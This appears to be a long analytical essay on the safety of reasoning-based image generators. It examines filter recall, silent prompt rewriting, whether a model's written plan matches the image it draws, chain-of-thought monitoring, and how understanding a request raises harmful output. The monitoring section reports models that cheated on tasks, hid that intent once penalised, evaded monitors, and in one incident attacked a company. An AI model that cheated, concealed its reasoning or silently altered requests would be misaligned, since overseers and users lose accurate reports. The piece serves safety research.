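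### Why the checks caught a smaller share

The simplest explanation is that the planner had already dealt with the easy cases. A planner and a prompt check both work by understanding the request, so they probably recognise many of the same requests as harmful. The requests that get past the planner would then be disproportionately ambiguous or well disguised, and the prompt check would catch a smaller share of them without having become any worse.

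The figures fit this account. Recall fell by 29 percentage points for the prompt check but by only 10 for the image check, which works on pixels and has less in common with the planner. But the planner's wording could also have lowered the prompt check's recall. OpenAI doesn't specify whether the prompt check in this test read the user's words, the refined prompt or both. A planner may turn a crude request into a neutral description of colours, clothes and positions, and a check that read only this description would have less evidence that the request was harmful.

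The pictures may also be harder to judge. Thinking mode can add small lettering and details from the web, and a violation may be in one line of an infographic. The planner may also soften a request only partway, leaving a picture close to the limit of the policy. The grader and the safety reasoning model would disagree most often about pictures like these, and each disagreement could count as a miss.

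OpenAI didn't test any of these explanations. It could do so by comparing recall on only the prompts that led to violating pictures in both modes. If recall were equal, the planner would have removed the easier cases, and 0.26 percent would never have been a realistic target. If recall were still lower in thinking mode, something about the planner's text or the pictures would be making the checks miss violations. In that case, giving the prompt check the user's original words might restore some of the lost recall.

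The prompt check is still worth running in thinking mode. It caught 49 of the 107 violating pictures that the image check missed.

### Repeated prompts and the developer's own grader

The test's first weakness is its sample. Thinking mode produced so few violating pictures on the first run of 3,112 prompts that OpenAI ran the same prompts again to collect more. The total, 6,944, is about 2.2 times the original number, so the prompts can't all have contributed equally. The card doesn't explain why or give the result of the first run alone, which would be the cleanest comparison with instant mode. The true rate of violating pictures would be higher than 6.7 percent if the extra pictures came mainly from prompts that rarely produce violating ones, and lower if they came mainly from prompts that often do.

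Repetition also makes the sample less informative than its size suggests. A prompt that gets past the planner and both checks once may do so again, so the 58 missed pictures may come from far fewer than 58 prompts. Ordinary sampling error is unlikely to explain so large a fall in recall, but a few prompts that repeatedly get through could account for much of it.

The grader is a second problem. Taking the consensus of ten judgements removes much of the random variation, but not mistakes the grader makes every time. The grader comes from the same company as the safety reasoning model and applies the same policy, so the two could make the same mistakes. If both wrongly classify a picture as harmless, it counts as a safe output.

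Even a small error of this kind would matter. The grader classed 6,480 thinking-mode pictures as following the policy. If 1 percent of them were violations that the checks also missed, they would add 65 pictures to the 58 known misses and raise the share shown from 0.84 to about 1.8 percent. Outside reviewers could estimate the error by examining a random sample of the pictures that passed, but OpenAI reports no such review.

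OpenAI also left out how often the Images 2.0 checks blocked harmless requests, though it published such a figure for GPT-4o's image generation in 2025. A system that blocked every picture would score 100 percent for safe outputs, so without this figure readers can't tell how much inconvenience came with the 99 percent score.

It is also uncertain how much of the fall from 22.0 to 6.7 percent is due to safe completion. OpenAI names it as the cause, but thinking mode also adds reasoning and web search. Yuan and colleagues isolated the effect for text by changing only the safety training, but OpenAI reports no such experiment for images. It also does not grade the severity of the remaining violations. If violations in thinking mode's images are as mild as those in GPT-5's written answers, thinking mode would reduce harm even though the shares of 0.87 and 0.84 percent are nearly equal.

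### Images 2.5 and 2.6

In September 2026, OpenAI published results for the two Images 2.5 models, the larger Sunburst and the smaller Flare, with Images 2.0 as the baseline.

| Model | Safe picture | Blocked | Violating picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunburst 2.5 | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Flare 2.5 | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |
| Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |

The test must have changed between April and September, because the rate for Images 2.0 itself rose from under 0.9 percent to 1.64 percent. The prompts may have been harder, and OpenAI may have changed the grader or the checks. The rise from 0.84 percent in April to 1.09 percent in September therefore doesn't show that OpenAI's protection got worse. OpenAI warns that the results apply only to a fixed set of prompts and to the particular models and safeguards it tested.

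In the September test, both new models produced more safe pictures than the old one, and the increase was statistically significant for both. They also showed fewer violating pictures, but none of those differences was significant, so they could be due to chance. OpenAI compared the models prompt by prompt, using a statistical test that counts only the prompts on which two models had different outcomes.

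The September results don't separate thinking mode from instant mode, even for Images 2.0. About 25 percent of the baseline's prompts ended in a block or a violating picture, which is closer to instant mode's 22.0 percent in April than to thinking mode's 6.7 percent. This may mean that OpenAI ran the baseline mostly without thinking, but the April and September tests used different prompts, so the resemblance is weak evidence. There is no published figure for how much the planner contributes to safety in Images 2.5.

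OpenAI broke the results down by subject, which it hadn't done in April. The table gives Sunburst's results, with the share shown by Images 2.0 in the last column.

| Policy area | Safe picture | Blocked | Shown | Shown by Images 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 2.07% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 1.93% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 2.56% |
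| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 1.51% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 1.06% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 2.54% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 2.45% |
| Other | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 2.08% |

Some of these groups are very small. The percentages for extremism are consistent with a set of 39 prompts, which would make the 2.56 percent for Images 2.0 a single picture. The rise in wrongdoing from 2.45 to 2.86 percent would also be just one more picture, out of about 245.

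The contrast between sexual content and wrongdoing is much larger. The checks blocked nearly nine in ten of the sexual requests, and almost nothing got through. For wrongdoing, most prompts led to a safe picture, but more than a fifth of the others ended with a violating picture on the user's screen. A picture that helps someone commit a crime may be harder to recognise than a realistic nude because it can look like any other diagram. The planner isn't necessarily responsible for a safe picture here, because some prompts fail to produce what their author wanted. In April, 78 percent of instant pictures followed the policy without any planning.

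OpenAI released Images 2.6 in November with another test. Arab48's *"تشات جي بي تي" يحصل على أدوات جديدة لإنشاء الصور المتحركة وتحريرها* (2026), an Arabic news report, gives the failure rates on 3,077 difficult prompts. The checks failed to stop violating pictures in 1.72 percent of cases for the new Sunburst and 2.14 percent for the new Flare, or about 53 and 66 pictures. OpenAI said the overall differences from Images 2.5 were not statistically significant. Both rates are higher than September's, but Arab48 doesn't give the 2.5 models' scores on the same prompts, so the rise could come from the prompts, the models or chance.

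The card for Images 2.6 also covers animated GIFs, according to Arab48. The movement or order of the frames can create a violation even when each frame is acceptable. OpenAI added checks for GIFs, some of them stricter than those for still pictures, but acknowledged that violations involving motion remain hard to detect. To make such a request safe, a planner would have to change the action in the sequence as well as the objects in each frame.

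### When the user isn't told

A safe completion in text usually makes clear what it has left out. GPT-5's reply to the fireworks question opened by saying it couldn't help with detailed instructions, then offered safety standards and a checklist for suppliers. Training encourages this by counting a clear explanation towards helpfulness. An image generator can return the substitute without comment, and OpenAI's cards don't indicate whether thinking mode notifies users when it has changed a request.

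The cycling club would notice the missing wound at once, but other substitutions are harder to spot. A teacher who asks for a picture of a First World War field hospital may get one with clean bandages and calm faces, and show it to a class as a fair impression of the place. The picture breaks no policy, so it would count as a success in every test described here.

Google had a related problem in February 2024, when it switched off the Gemini app's ability to generate pictures of people three weeks after adding it. Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* that critics including Elon Musk had called the company "woke" after Gemini misrepresented the race of historical figures.

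Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to avoid violent or sexual pictures and pictures of real people. It also wanted a request for football players, or for someone walking a dog, to return people of more than one ethnicity, since its users live all over the world. But the tuning did not account for requests where a range of people was clearly wrong, such as those about a particular historical setting, so the model overcompensated in some cases. Over time, the model also became far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts entirely.

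Raghavan doesn't specify whether the tuning changed the wording of prompts, the weights of a model or both, so the case doesn't prove that a rewritten prompt caused the errors. Gemini at the time generated images with Imagen 2, a separate image model, and Google didn't mention a planner that reasoned about each request. A current planner should be better at recognising that a scene is historical. The case is still relevant because Google applied a reasonable aim to requests it didn't suit, without telling the user. Each user saw only a few odd pictures, and Google changed course after the complaints became public.

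Outside testers have seen signs of silent rewriting in a newer Google model. XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* compares Nano Banana Pro with Seedream 4.5, an image generator from ByteDance, on a set of harmful requests called T2ISafety. Nano Banana Pro produced a safe result for 52 percent of them and Seedream for 40 percent. XSafeAI partly attributes the difference to "implicit sanitization", in which Nano Banana Pro changes the prompt to make the picture safer. Seedream either blocks a request or tends to produce something highly toxic when the request gets past its filters. The scores compare whole products, so the 12-point gap doesn't measure the effect of rewriting. Both models did badly on violent and disturbing content.

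Not telling users that their request was changed is most likely to mislead those who asked in good faith about something they had never seen. An attacker can see that the wound is missing as easily as the cycling club can. Keeping quiet may still give attackers less to work with, because an attacker who is refused learns that the wording failed and may try again, while a bland picture reveals less about which words caused the trouble.

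A sentence under the picture, such as "I replaced the injury with a damaged helmet", would remove most of this risk. Developers who use OpenAI's Responses API can already compare the user's prompt with the revised one and write such a notice themselves, but they wouldn't see any changes made in the image model's own planning. To find out how often the problem occurs, OpenAI could run harmless but delicate requests, such as surgical illustrations and war scenes, in both modes. It could then count how many pictures left out something the user asked for and how many came with an explanation.

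## Whether the plan shows what the image will contain

A notice such as "I replaced the injury with a damaged helmet" describes a change to the planner's text. It is true of the poster only if the renderer drew the helmet and left out the wound. Anyone who approves an image by reading the plan (the reasoning trace and the refined prompt) also assumes that the image will contain what the plan describes and nothing else important.

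Whether the plan shows what the image will contain is easiest to test on requests with a single right answer, because a grader can then judge the plan and the picture separately. *UReason* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open unified models this way on 2,000 tasks.

### One plan, drawn with and without the reasoning

Each task describes its subject indirectly. In one, three green apples lie on a table. Someone moves two into a white bowl, then puts one back. The picture should show two apples on the table and one in the bowl. Other tasks ask for the object that a piece of code describes, a layout that follows a set of rules, an object after several changes, or a word the model has to work out from clues.

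People wrote 500 of the tasks. Gemini 3 Pro generated ten variations on each, and the annotators kept the best three after checking and correcting them. Every task has a written criterion, such as the number of apples in each place, and a language model that accepts images checks whether the output meets it.

Write $P$ for the request, $M$ for the model and $I$ for the image. In the "request only" setting, the model draws straight away:

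$$I=M(P)$$

In the "full context" setting, it first writes a text $R$:

$$[R,I]=M(P),\qquad R=[R_t,R_p]$$

$R_t$ is the reasoning and $R_p$ is the refined prompt at the end. The model draws with the request and all of $R$ in its context. In the "refined prompt only" setting, Yang and colleagues keep the refined prompt from the full-context run, discard the request and the reasoning, and have the same model draw from what is left:

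$$I=M(R_p)$$

The refined prompt is identical in both runs, so a model that draws what it planned should score about the same in each. The table shows the percentage of correct images on a 500-task subset that the team used for most of its experiments. The last column shows how often the written plan gave the right answer, which the team measured for five models.

| Model | Request only | Full context | Refined prompt only | Correct plans |
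|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 6.6 | 17.8 | 62.6 | 93.4 |
| UniCoT-v2 | 4.2 | 23.4 | 62.0 | – |
| SRUM | 6.2 | 16.6 | 59.8 | 91.6 |
| Bagel-Zebra-CoT | 6.2 | 14.4 | 51.8 | 85.8 |
| ThinkMorph | 5.4 | 15.4 | 51.4 | 87.4 |
| UniCoT | 8.2 | 22.0 | 48.6 | 86.4 |
| T2I-R1 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 24.2 | – |
| UniMoE2 | 5.0 | 6.8 | 14.4 | – |

On all 2,000 tasks, BAGEL scored 8.2, 20.2 and 64.6 percent, the last with the refined prompt alone. All eight models did best with that prompt alone, but their results aren't all independent, because several, such as Bagel-Zebra-CoT, are further-trained versions of BAGEL. T2I-R1 and UniMoE2 gained less from dropping the context, 19.0 and 7.6 points respectively.

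BAGEL's plan was right 93.4 percent of the time, so it usually had the correct answer in writing before it drew the wrong picture. Even if every correct picture followed a correct plan, the share of correct plans that led to a correct picture in the full-context setting was at most

$$\frac{17.8}{93.4}\approx 19\%$$

A reviewer who approved BAGEL's correct plans without looking at the images would have been wrong at least 80 percent of the time. With the refined prompt alone, the reviewer would have been wrong at least 33 percent of the time.

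The difference was largest for lettering tasks. BAGEL got 11 percent of them right with the full context and 86 percent with the refined prompt alone. In one failure with the full context, the refined prompt contained the word "FIRE" and the picture showed "EIME".

### Why the reasoning spoils the picture

A complete trace was about four times as long as the refined prompt, but that extra length alone seems to have had only a small effect. When Yang and colleagues repeated BAGEL's refined prompt four times, accuracy fell only from 62.6 to 60.4 percent. With eight repetitions, it was 56.6 percent. Changing the format of the text made even less difference.

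Poor plans don't explain many of the errors either. When BAGEL generated images from descriptions that people had checked against the right answer, it scored 69.6 percent, only 7 points more than with its own refined prompts.

The most informative test kept the refined prompt fixed and changed the text before it. Accuracy was 21.0 percent when that text was BAGEL's own reasoning and 16.4 percent when it was reasoning from an unrelated task. Most of the drop in accuracy therefore comes from having other reasoning before the prompt, even when that reasoning is about a different subject.

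The team also looked at attention, the weights that determine how strongly each part of the picture draws on each token of the text. BAGEL gave a token in the refined prompt an average weight of 4.85, compared with 2.56 for a token in the reasoning and 1.85 for one in the request (in ten-thousandths). These are averages per token, so if the reasoning was about three times as long as the refined prompt, it received roughly 1.6 times as much attention in total. ThinkMorph and T2I-R1 showed a similar pattern.

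In one example, a taco vendor is about to add sour cream when the customer shouts "No dairy!" The model reasoned correctly that the taco should have no cream, but the picture had cream on it. For the part of the picture showing the cream, the word "cream" in the reasoning was among the ten tokens with the most attention. In another example, a short program removes a driver's sunglasses when the driver enters a tunnel. The model again reasoned correctly, but the picture still showed the driver wearing sunglasses.

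Attention weights can't prove that a word caused an object to appear, and Yang and colleagues claim only that this interference may be part of the explanation. The test that kept the refined prompt fixed is better evidence, because only the text before the prompt changed.

Finally, the team sorted BAGEL's failures in the full-context setting:

- In 75.4 percent, the plan was right but the picture had the wrong number, position, attribute or lettering.
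- In 10.6 percent, the model misunderstood the task, for example by drawing the program's code instead of the piece of jewellery it described.
- In 8.2 percent, the picture contained something that nobody had mentioned, such as yellow roses in a garden.
- In 5.8 percent, the reasoning was wrong.

Since 82.2 percent of the pictures failed, about 62 percent of all pictures combined a right plan with a wrong drawing.

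### Checking the grader, and why closed systems are missing

Three graduate students judged the pictures and traces themselves. They covered all 500 tasks for UniCoT and applied the same procedure to BAGEL and T2I-R1. Their judgments matched the automatic grader's on 92.4 to 93.1 percent of the pictures and the trace-grading model's on 96.2 to 97.2 percent of the traces.

The agreement figure for pictures slightly overstates the grader's reliability, because most of the pictures failed. A grader that always answered "no" would have agreed with people on roughly three-quarters of UniCoT's pictures. Two other graders, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, provide a stronger check. For UniCoT, they found gaps of 26.8 and 26.2 points between the full context and the refined prompt alone, close to the original grader's 26.6.

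The choice of tasks limits the result more than the grader does. Many of the requests mention things that must not be in the final picture, such as the cancelled sour cream. An everyday request like "a red bus in the rain" does not, so BAGEL's 17.8 percent is weak evidence about everyday use. Reasoning in the context improved BAGEL's score on WISE, so it can do more good than harm.

Yang and colleagues left out closed systems such as Nano Banana Pro because their comparison requires the full reasoning and control over what the model draws from, and Google's API provides neither. Google also doesn't disclose whether one network does both the reasoning and the drawing, or whether a hidden step first reduces the text to a refined prompt. If there is such a step, the product may behave more like the refined-prompt-only setting. OpenAI's Responses API resembles that setting from the outside, except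 that the image model also does its own planning.

Adding a separate planner doesn't by itself ensure that the image matches the plan. *Unified Thinker* (2026) shows edits in which Qwen's editing model received correct reasoning from a separate planner and still produced an unfaithful picture. It proposes training the planner based on the pictures its plans produce. The benchmark *GIR-Bench* (2025) also found that models often identify the right subject and then fail to draw it. It attributes this partly to the narrow connection between the language model and the image generator in systems such as BAGEL and Qwen-Image. Another suspected cause is a lack of training examples that pair each step of reasoning with an intermediate picture.

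### What follows for approving plans

UReason contains no harmful requests, so any conclusions about safety are inferences from its results. The most obvious inference is that approving the plan can't replace inspecting the image, because a plan that passes a check is only weak evidence of what the image will contain.

Most of BAGEL's mistakes would be harmless in practice, since something like an extra apple breaks no policy. The cream and the sunglasses are more worrying because the reasoning mentioned them only to rule them out. A planner has to write this kind of reasoning to make a harmful request safe. For the cycling club's poster, it would probably mention the wound to rule it out. If a unified model then draws the image with this text in its context, the word "wound" could make a wound more likely to appear.

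That is a guess, but it would be easy to test. Researchers could give an open unified model requests that call for a safe substitute, have it generate images both from the full context and from the refined prompt alone, and count how many in each group violate the safety policy. If the full context produced more violations, some of the safety benefit of planning would be lost when the model turns the text into an image.

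Generating the image from the refined prompt alone may therefore help with both accuracy and review. It made images more accurate in every model that Yang and colleagues tested, and it gives the reviewer a shorter text that contains every word influencing the image. Wu and colleagues' ReasonUni already works this way.

This approach has drawbacks. The renderer doesn't receive details that the refined prompt leaves out. A renderer that follows instructions more closely will also draw a harmful plan more faithfully, so a mistake in checking the refined prompt matters more. The refined prompt alone also may not show why someone wants the picture.

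But the renderer could receive only the refined prompt, while the safety check also receives the user's words, the reasoning and the sources. Yang and colleagues mention a different remedy, adapting methods that suppress unsafe concepts during drawing so that they suppress distracting words. This is harder than blocking a fixed list, because the system would have to identify the distracting words in each trace.

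### What a plan can reveal that the picture hides

A plan that predicts the image badly can still be good evidence of things the image doesn't show. Reviewers may learn from the trace whether a picture of a man at a lectern is a portrait he ordered or a news photograph someone wants to forge. They may also learn that the addresses on a leaflet come from last year's list, or that the planner made up the market figures on a slide.

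Research on language models supports reading the trace for such purposes. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring a model's actions and outputs alone. "Chain of thought" is the usual name for a language model's reasoning trace, and "monitorability" is, roughly, how well a monitor can detect particular behaviour. The paper behind that page, *Monitoring Monitorability*, scores it as

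$$g^2=\text{TPR}\times\text{TNR}$$

TPR is the share of bad cases that the monitor flags, and TNR is the share of harmless cases that it clears. A monitor that flags 90 percent of the bad cases and clears 80 percent of the harmless ones scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0 because its TNR is 0.

Models can state their intentions plainly in the traces. In OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), models that were about to cheat on a programming task often wrote that they would, in phrases like "Let's hack", and a second language model could detect this.

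Traces are also useful after an incident. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research led an outside investigation into how a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. He wrote that the work would have been much harder without reasoning transcripts, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana* (2026).

If the trace shows that the user wants to fake a news photograph, the image reviewer has good reason to stop, or at least to look harder at the picture. A trace with nothing suspicious in it is weaker evidence that the image is acceptable, because the renderer may depart from the plan and the planner may not have written everything down.

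### Are the traces complete and honest?

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from several organisations called this source of evidence promising but imperfect, and warned that it might not last. They asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

Training can break the link between the plan and the image. When OpenAI penalised models for writing about cheating in their reasoning, the models still cheated some of the time and learned to hide their intent. The company therefore advises against putting strong training pressure on the reasoning. The same could plausibly happen with an image planner. If a developer rewarded it for traces that never mention gore or a celebrity's name, the traces might leave these out while the images stayed the same.

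The refined prompt differs from the reasoning because the renderer acts on it, so the developer has to train the planner to keep it safe. But a planner often writes its reasoning and refined prompt in a single passage, so training one could affect the other. I know of no published test of this for images.

In March 2026, OpenAI still found its models' reasoning generally interpretable and easy to monitor. That September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

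OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) suggests that the trend will continue. OpenAI measured how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well they can control what they write. Better basic training and some architecture changes made models better at solving problems without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase their control over what they write. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor by reading their reasoning.

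These results come from language models doing tasks other than planning images, but they are still relevant because OpenAI says the thinking mode of Images 2.0 uses "our reasoning stack". *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, also quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the models that can rewrite image prompts, evades monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests.

With images, omission is probably a bigger worry than deliberate concealment. If a planner can choose a face, a source or a date without writing about it, a reviewer won't find that choice in the trace, even if every sentence there is true. Deliberate concealment seems less likely because much of the evidence on evasion comes from tests that instruct a model to avoid detection, and a planner working on a leaflet has no obvious reason to do so.

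There is some evidence that training can also improve matters. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model for reasoning that is informative about its own output. The underlying measure is mutual information. For a trace $z$ and an output $o$, it is

$$\text{MI}(z;o)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(o\mid z)}{p(o)}\right]$$

Here $p(o)$ is the probability of the output before anyone reads the trace, and $p(o\mid z)$ is its probability afterwards. The measure is zero if reading the trace doesn't change the output's probability. The training needs neither labelled examples nor a monitor, so the model isn't learning to get past a particular check. The training improved monitorability in three models whose traces the researchers had deliberately made less useful. In unaltered models, it helped monitors predict unsafe answers.

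Applied to images, such a reward might make planners less likely to leave important decisions out of the trace, but it wouldn't guarantee that the trace describes the picture correctly. If a model reliably drew cream whenever it wrote "no cream", the trace would be highly informative in the mathematical sense but would still mislead anyone who read it literally.

### Who gets to read the trace

The company that runs the planner can read everything the planner writes. OpenAI monitors everything GPT-6 Astra and similar models do inside the company, including their reasoning. It has added a parallel system that looks for misaligned behaviour by Astra when customers use it with tools. OpenAI doesn't say whether this covers image planning.

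Customers see only parts of the planner's text, such as OpenAI's rewritten prompts and the thoughts that Google can return. There is a legitimate reason to withhold some of the reasoning, since OpenAI points out that an unrestricted trace may itself break its content rules. OpenAI suggests that a separate model could summarise or clean the trace for users. A customer who reads such a summary has to trust that the second model kept the sentence about last year's list.

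Outside reviewers depend on the company's permission. The UK's AI Security Institute evaluated GPT-6 Astra's monitorability, as described in a section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). To repeat UReason's comparison on a commercial image generator, a reviewer would need the request, the reasoning, the refined prompt and the finished picture for the same set of prompts, and a way to make the system draw from the refined prompt alone. Anyone who can run an open model already has all of these.

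## What better understanding of a request makes worse

Some harmful requests never produced a harmful picture because older generators misinterpreted them. Suppose someone uses slang to ask for a picture that mocks a religious group. A generator that doesn't recognise the slang returns something muddled or unrelated, but one that interprets it correctly can draw the hateful picture. "Understanding" in this section means only that the picture matches the request's meaning.

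The same ability can also help a system recognise the request as hateful and turn it down. Let $u$ be the share of harmful requests that a generator interprets correctly and is able to draw, and let $r$ be the share of those that it refuses or makes harmless. The share that ends in a harmful picture is then

$$h=u\,(1-r)$$

An older generator might have $u=0.2$ and $r=0$, so $h$ is 0.2. If a planner raises $u$ to 0.9, the system has to refuse or alter at least 1 − 0.2/0.9 = 78 percent of the requests it understands to keep $h$ from rising. Nobody designed the protection that comes from a low $u$, and it shrinks whenever a developer improves the product.

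### Two diffusion models against five unified ones

In March 2026, a team led by CISPA, a German research centre for information security, compared the two kinds of generator in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026). They tested two diffusion models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and its faster Turbo version, and five open unified multimodal models: BAGEL, Janus, Janus Pro, TokenFlow and VILA-U. They switched off all external filters in the main test, so the results describe the models alone.

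The 1,184 prompts were meant to elicit sexual, violent, disturbing, hateful or political pictures. Of these, 500 were toxic posts from the anonymous forum 4chan, 404 came from Lexica, a site that hosts Stable Diffusion pictures with their prompts, and 220 came from an existing test set. The team made 30 more by putting unsafe phrases into a short fixed template, and another 30 by rewriting those by hand as long, detailed sentences.

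Each model generated ten pictures per prompt, 82,880 in all. OpenAI's Moderation API, an automatic classifier, labelled each picture safe or unsafe, and a prompt's "unsafe score" is the share of its ten pictures labelled unsafe. Leng and colleagues chose this classifier because its labels matched people's on 89.2 percent of 400 sample pictures, compared with 73.5 and 59.0 percent for the two alternatives.

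On the long prompts, the mean unsafe score was 0.280 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and 0.200 for Turbo. The unified models ranged from 0.300 for TokenFlow to 0.613 for Janus Pro. The diffusion models also scored lower on the other four sets of prompts.

The gap at the top of that range is large, but at the bottom, TokenFlow's 0.300 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large's 0.280 differ by only six pictures out of 300 (30 prompts with ten pictures each). The team also ran the pictures through an image filter and rescored them, counting every blocked picture as safe. The last column of the table comes from a separate test of damaged pictures.

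| Model | Forum posts, filter on | Short template, filter on | Long template, filter on | Damaged pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.027 | 0.277 | 0.190 | 80.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 0.014 | 0.203 | 0.150 | 66.0% |
| BAGEL | 0.144 | 0.267 | 0.327 | 4.5% |
| Janus | 0.147 | 0.543 | 0.373 | 4.5% |
| Janus Pro | 0.100 | 0.523 | 0.443 | 0% |
| TokenFlow | 0.100 | 0.310 | 0.300 | 0% |
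| VILA-U | 0.369 | 0.553 | 0.460 | 0% |

Leng and colleagues are nearly right to conclude that the unified models remain consistently worse with the filter on, but BAGEL scored slightly below Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large on the short template.

The longer wording also had less effect than the team's explanation would suggest. With the filter on, every model except BAGEL scored lower on the long version, and Janus's score fell by 31 percent, the same as Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large's. If diffusion models were safer because they process long sentences poorly, only their scores should have dropped.

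The ranking also depends on the classifier. With the second-best one, Janus scored 0.313 on the long prompts, below both Stable Diffusion models (0.383 and 0.337) and below FLUX.1-schnell (0.350), a third diffusion model. This classifier agrees with people less often, so its results count for less, but they show that the two groups overlap.

### Damaged pictures that count as safe

While checking the results, Leng and colleagues noticed that the diffusion models often returned black patches, meaningless shapes or garbled text. To measure this, they picked 50 of the forum posts for their varied and complicated language. They wrote a harmless version of each by replacing the offensive words, generated images from both versions with every model, and counted the damaged ones.

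Of the pictures made for the unsafe posts, 80.0 percent from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large were damaged, compared with 66.0 percent from Turbo and at most 4.5 percent from any unified model. The classifier labelled 99.4 percent of these damaged pictures safe, which lowered the models' unsafe scores.

The two diffusion models damaged 75.5 and 66.5 percent of the pictures for the harmless versions, almost the same as for the offensive ones. The offensive words were therefore not the main cause, and the damage was not a hidden safeguard. Forum posts are written for other people in a conversation and look little like the captions a diffusion model learns from. Part of the older models' safety came from their inability to handle such text.

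A rough correction shows how much this could matter. If a share $d$ of the pictures is damaged and nearly all of those count as safe, the unsafe score $U$ understates the rate among intact pictures, $q$:

$$q\approx\frac{U}{1-d}$$

With the filter on, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large scored 0.027 on the forum posts. Dividing by 0.20 gives a corrected rate of 0.135, which is inside the unified models' range of about 0.10 to 0.37. Turbo's score of 0.014 becomes 0.041 after correction, which is still below that range. With the second classifier and no filter, Turbo's corrected rate is inside the unified models' range, while Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large's is below it.

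The correction is probably too large, because the team chose the 50 posts for their difficulty and the damage rate over all 500 is likely lower. Leng and colleagues could resolve this by scoring only the intact pictures. Until then, their study shows that the diffusion models produced fewer unsafe pictures, but not that they were less likely to draw an unsafe scene they had understood.

A damaged picture protects a user who stumbles on a disturbing prompt, but it does little to stop a determined user, who can see that the picture failed and describe the scene more plainly.

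### Idioms, Chinese and details nobody specified

One forum post used a crude idiom for a filthy, run-down place. The two diffusion models drew the idiom literally or drew something unrelated. Janus and VILA-U drew squalid, decaying surroundings, as the writer meant. That picture is hardly dangerous, but the same understanding would lead a model to draw what a hateful or violent idiom means.

The Chinese test shows the clearest contrast. Leng and colleagues translated the 30 long prompts into Chinese and had bilingual experts correct the translations. Both diffusion models scored zero. They produced damaged or unrelated pictures, presumably because their text encoders were trained mostly on English.

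The unified models still drew unsafe pictures from the Chinese prompts, though fewer than from the English ones. Janus scored 0.183 and VILA-U 0.243, compared with 0.373 and 0.460 on the same prompts in English, even after filtering. Their incomplete grasp of Chinese seems to have given some protection, as the formula for $h$ would predict if refusals stay at zero.

If a diffusion model can't read Chinese, a score of zero for harmful images on Chinese prompts doesn't show whether it is safe in Chinese. A later version with a better text encoder could produce harmful images at a high rate with no change in safety training. Before relying on the score, developers would have to check that the model can follow harmless requests in Chinese.

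Leng and colleagues also wrote ten sexual prompts that didn't mention gender, and two people labelled the apparent gender of the figures. Women made up 80 percent of the figures from BAGEL, 62.7 percent from VILA-U, 55.6 percent from Janus and 18 percent from Janus Pro. The team didn't run this test on the diffusion models, so the results can't show that better understanding makes the skew worse. The large difference between Janus and Janus Pro, two versions of the same design, suggests that training matters more than the type of model.

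### Telling the pictures from photographs

The second half of the study is about whether software can recognise the pictures as fakes. These detectors look for traces of generation in the pixels, and unlike provenance marks, they don't require cooperation from the generator's developer.

Leng and colleagues took 2,000 harmless captions from two standard photo collections and generated one picture per caption with each of the seven models, 14,000 in total. They ran the pictures through two commercial detectors, Winston.AI and Illuminarty, and two research detectors, DE-FAKE and AIorNot-SigLIP2. They measured each detector's accuracy as the share of these pictures it classified as fake.

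All four detectors generally did worse on pictures from the unified models than on those from the diffusion models. The difference was largest for AIorNot-SigLIP2. On one of the two collections, that detector recognised more than 81 percent of the pictures from each diffusion model, but only 60.0 percent of VILA-U's and 47.8 percent of Janus's. DE-FAKE did well on all seven models, though its rate was slightly lower for the unified ones. This first test contained no real photographs, so it doesn't show how often the detectors would mislabel them as fake.

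The detectors' training seems to explain most of this. Their developers trained them mainly on images from diffusion models, and the unified models leave different traces. When the team retrained DE-FAKE from scratch on 42,000 images, half real and half from the seven generators, its accuracy rose above 90 percent for every generator. Fine-tuning the existing detector on 2,800 images helped less, but raised accuracy by up to 20 percent on some unified models.

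The improvement didn't carry over to generators missing from the training data. A version trained only on Janus's pictures recognised them almost perfectly but did badly on pictures from other generators, including the other unified models. A detector's owner therefore has to collect new examples whenever an important generator appears, and for a commercial detector only the vendor can do that. The best retrained detector also became less reliable when the unified models drew from more detailed descriptions, which matters for planners because they routinely write such descriptions.

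### Commercial products and clearer prompts

The study is limited because all five unified models are open research systems and the main test ran without the safeguards of a product. The seven models it compares also differ in training data and size, as well as in how well they interpret language. For example, TokenFlow can't produce explicit pictures at all, for reasons unrelated to how it interprets the prompt.

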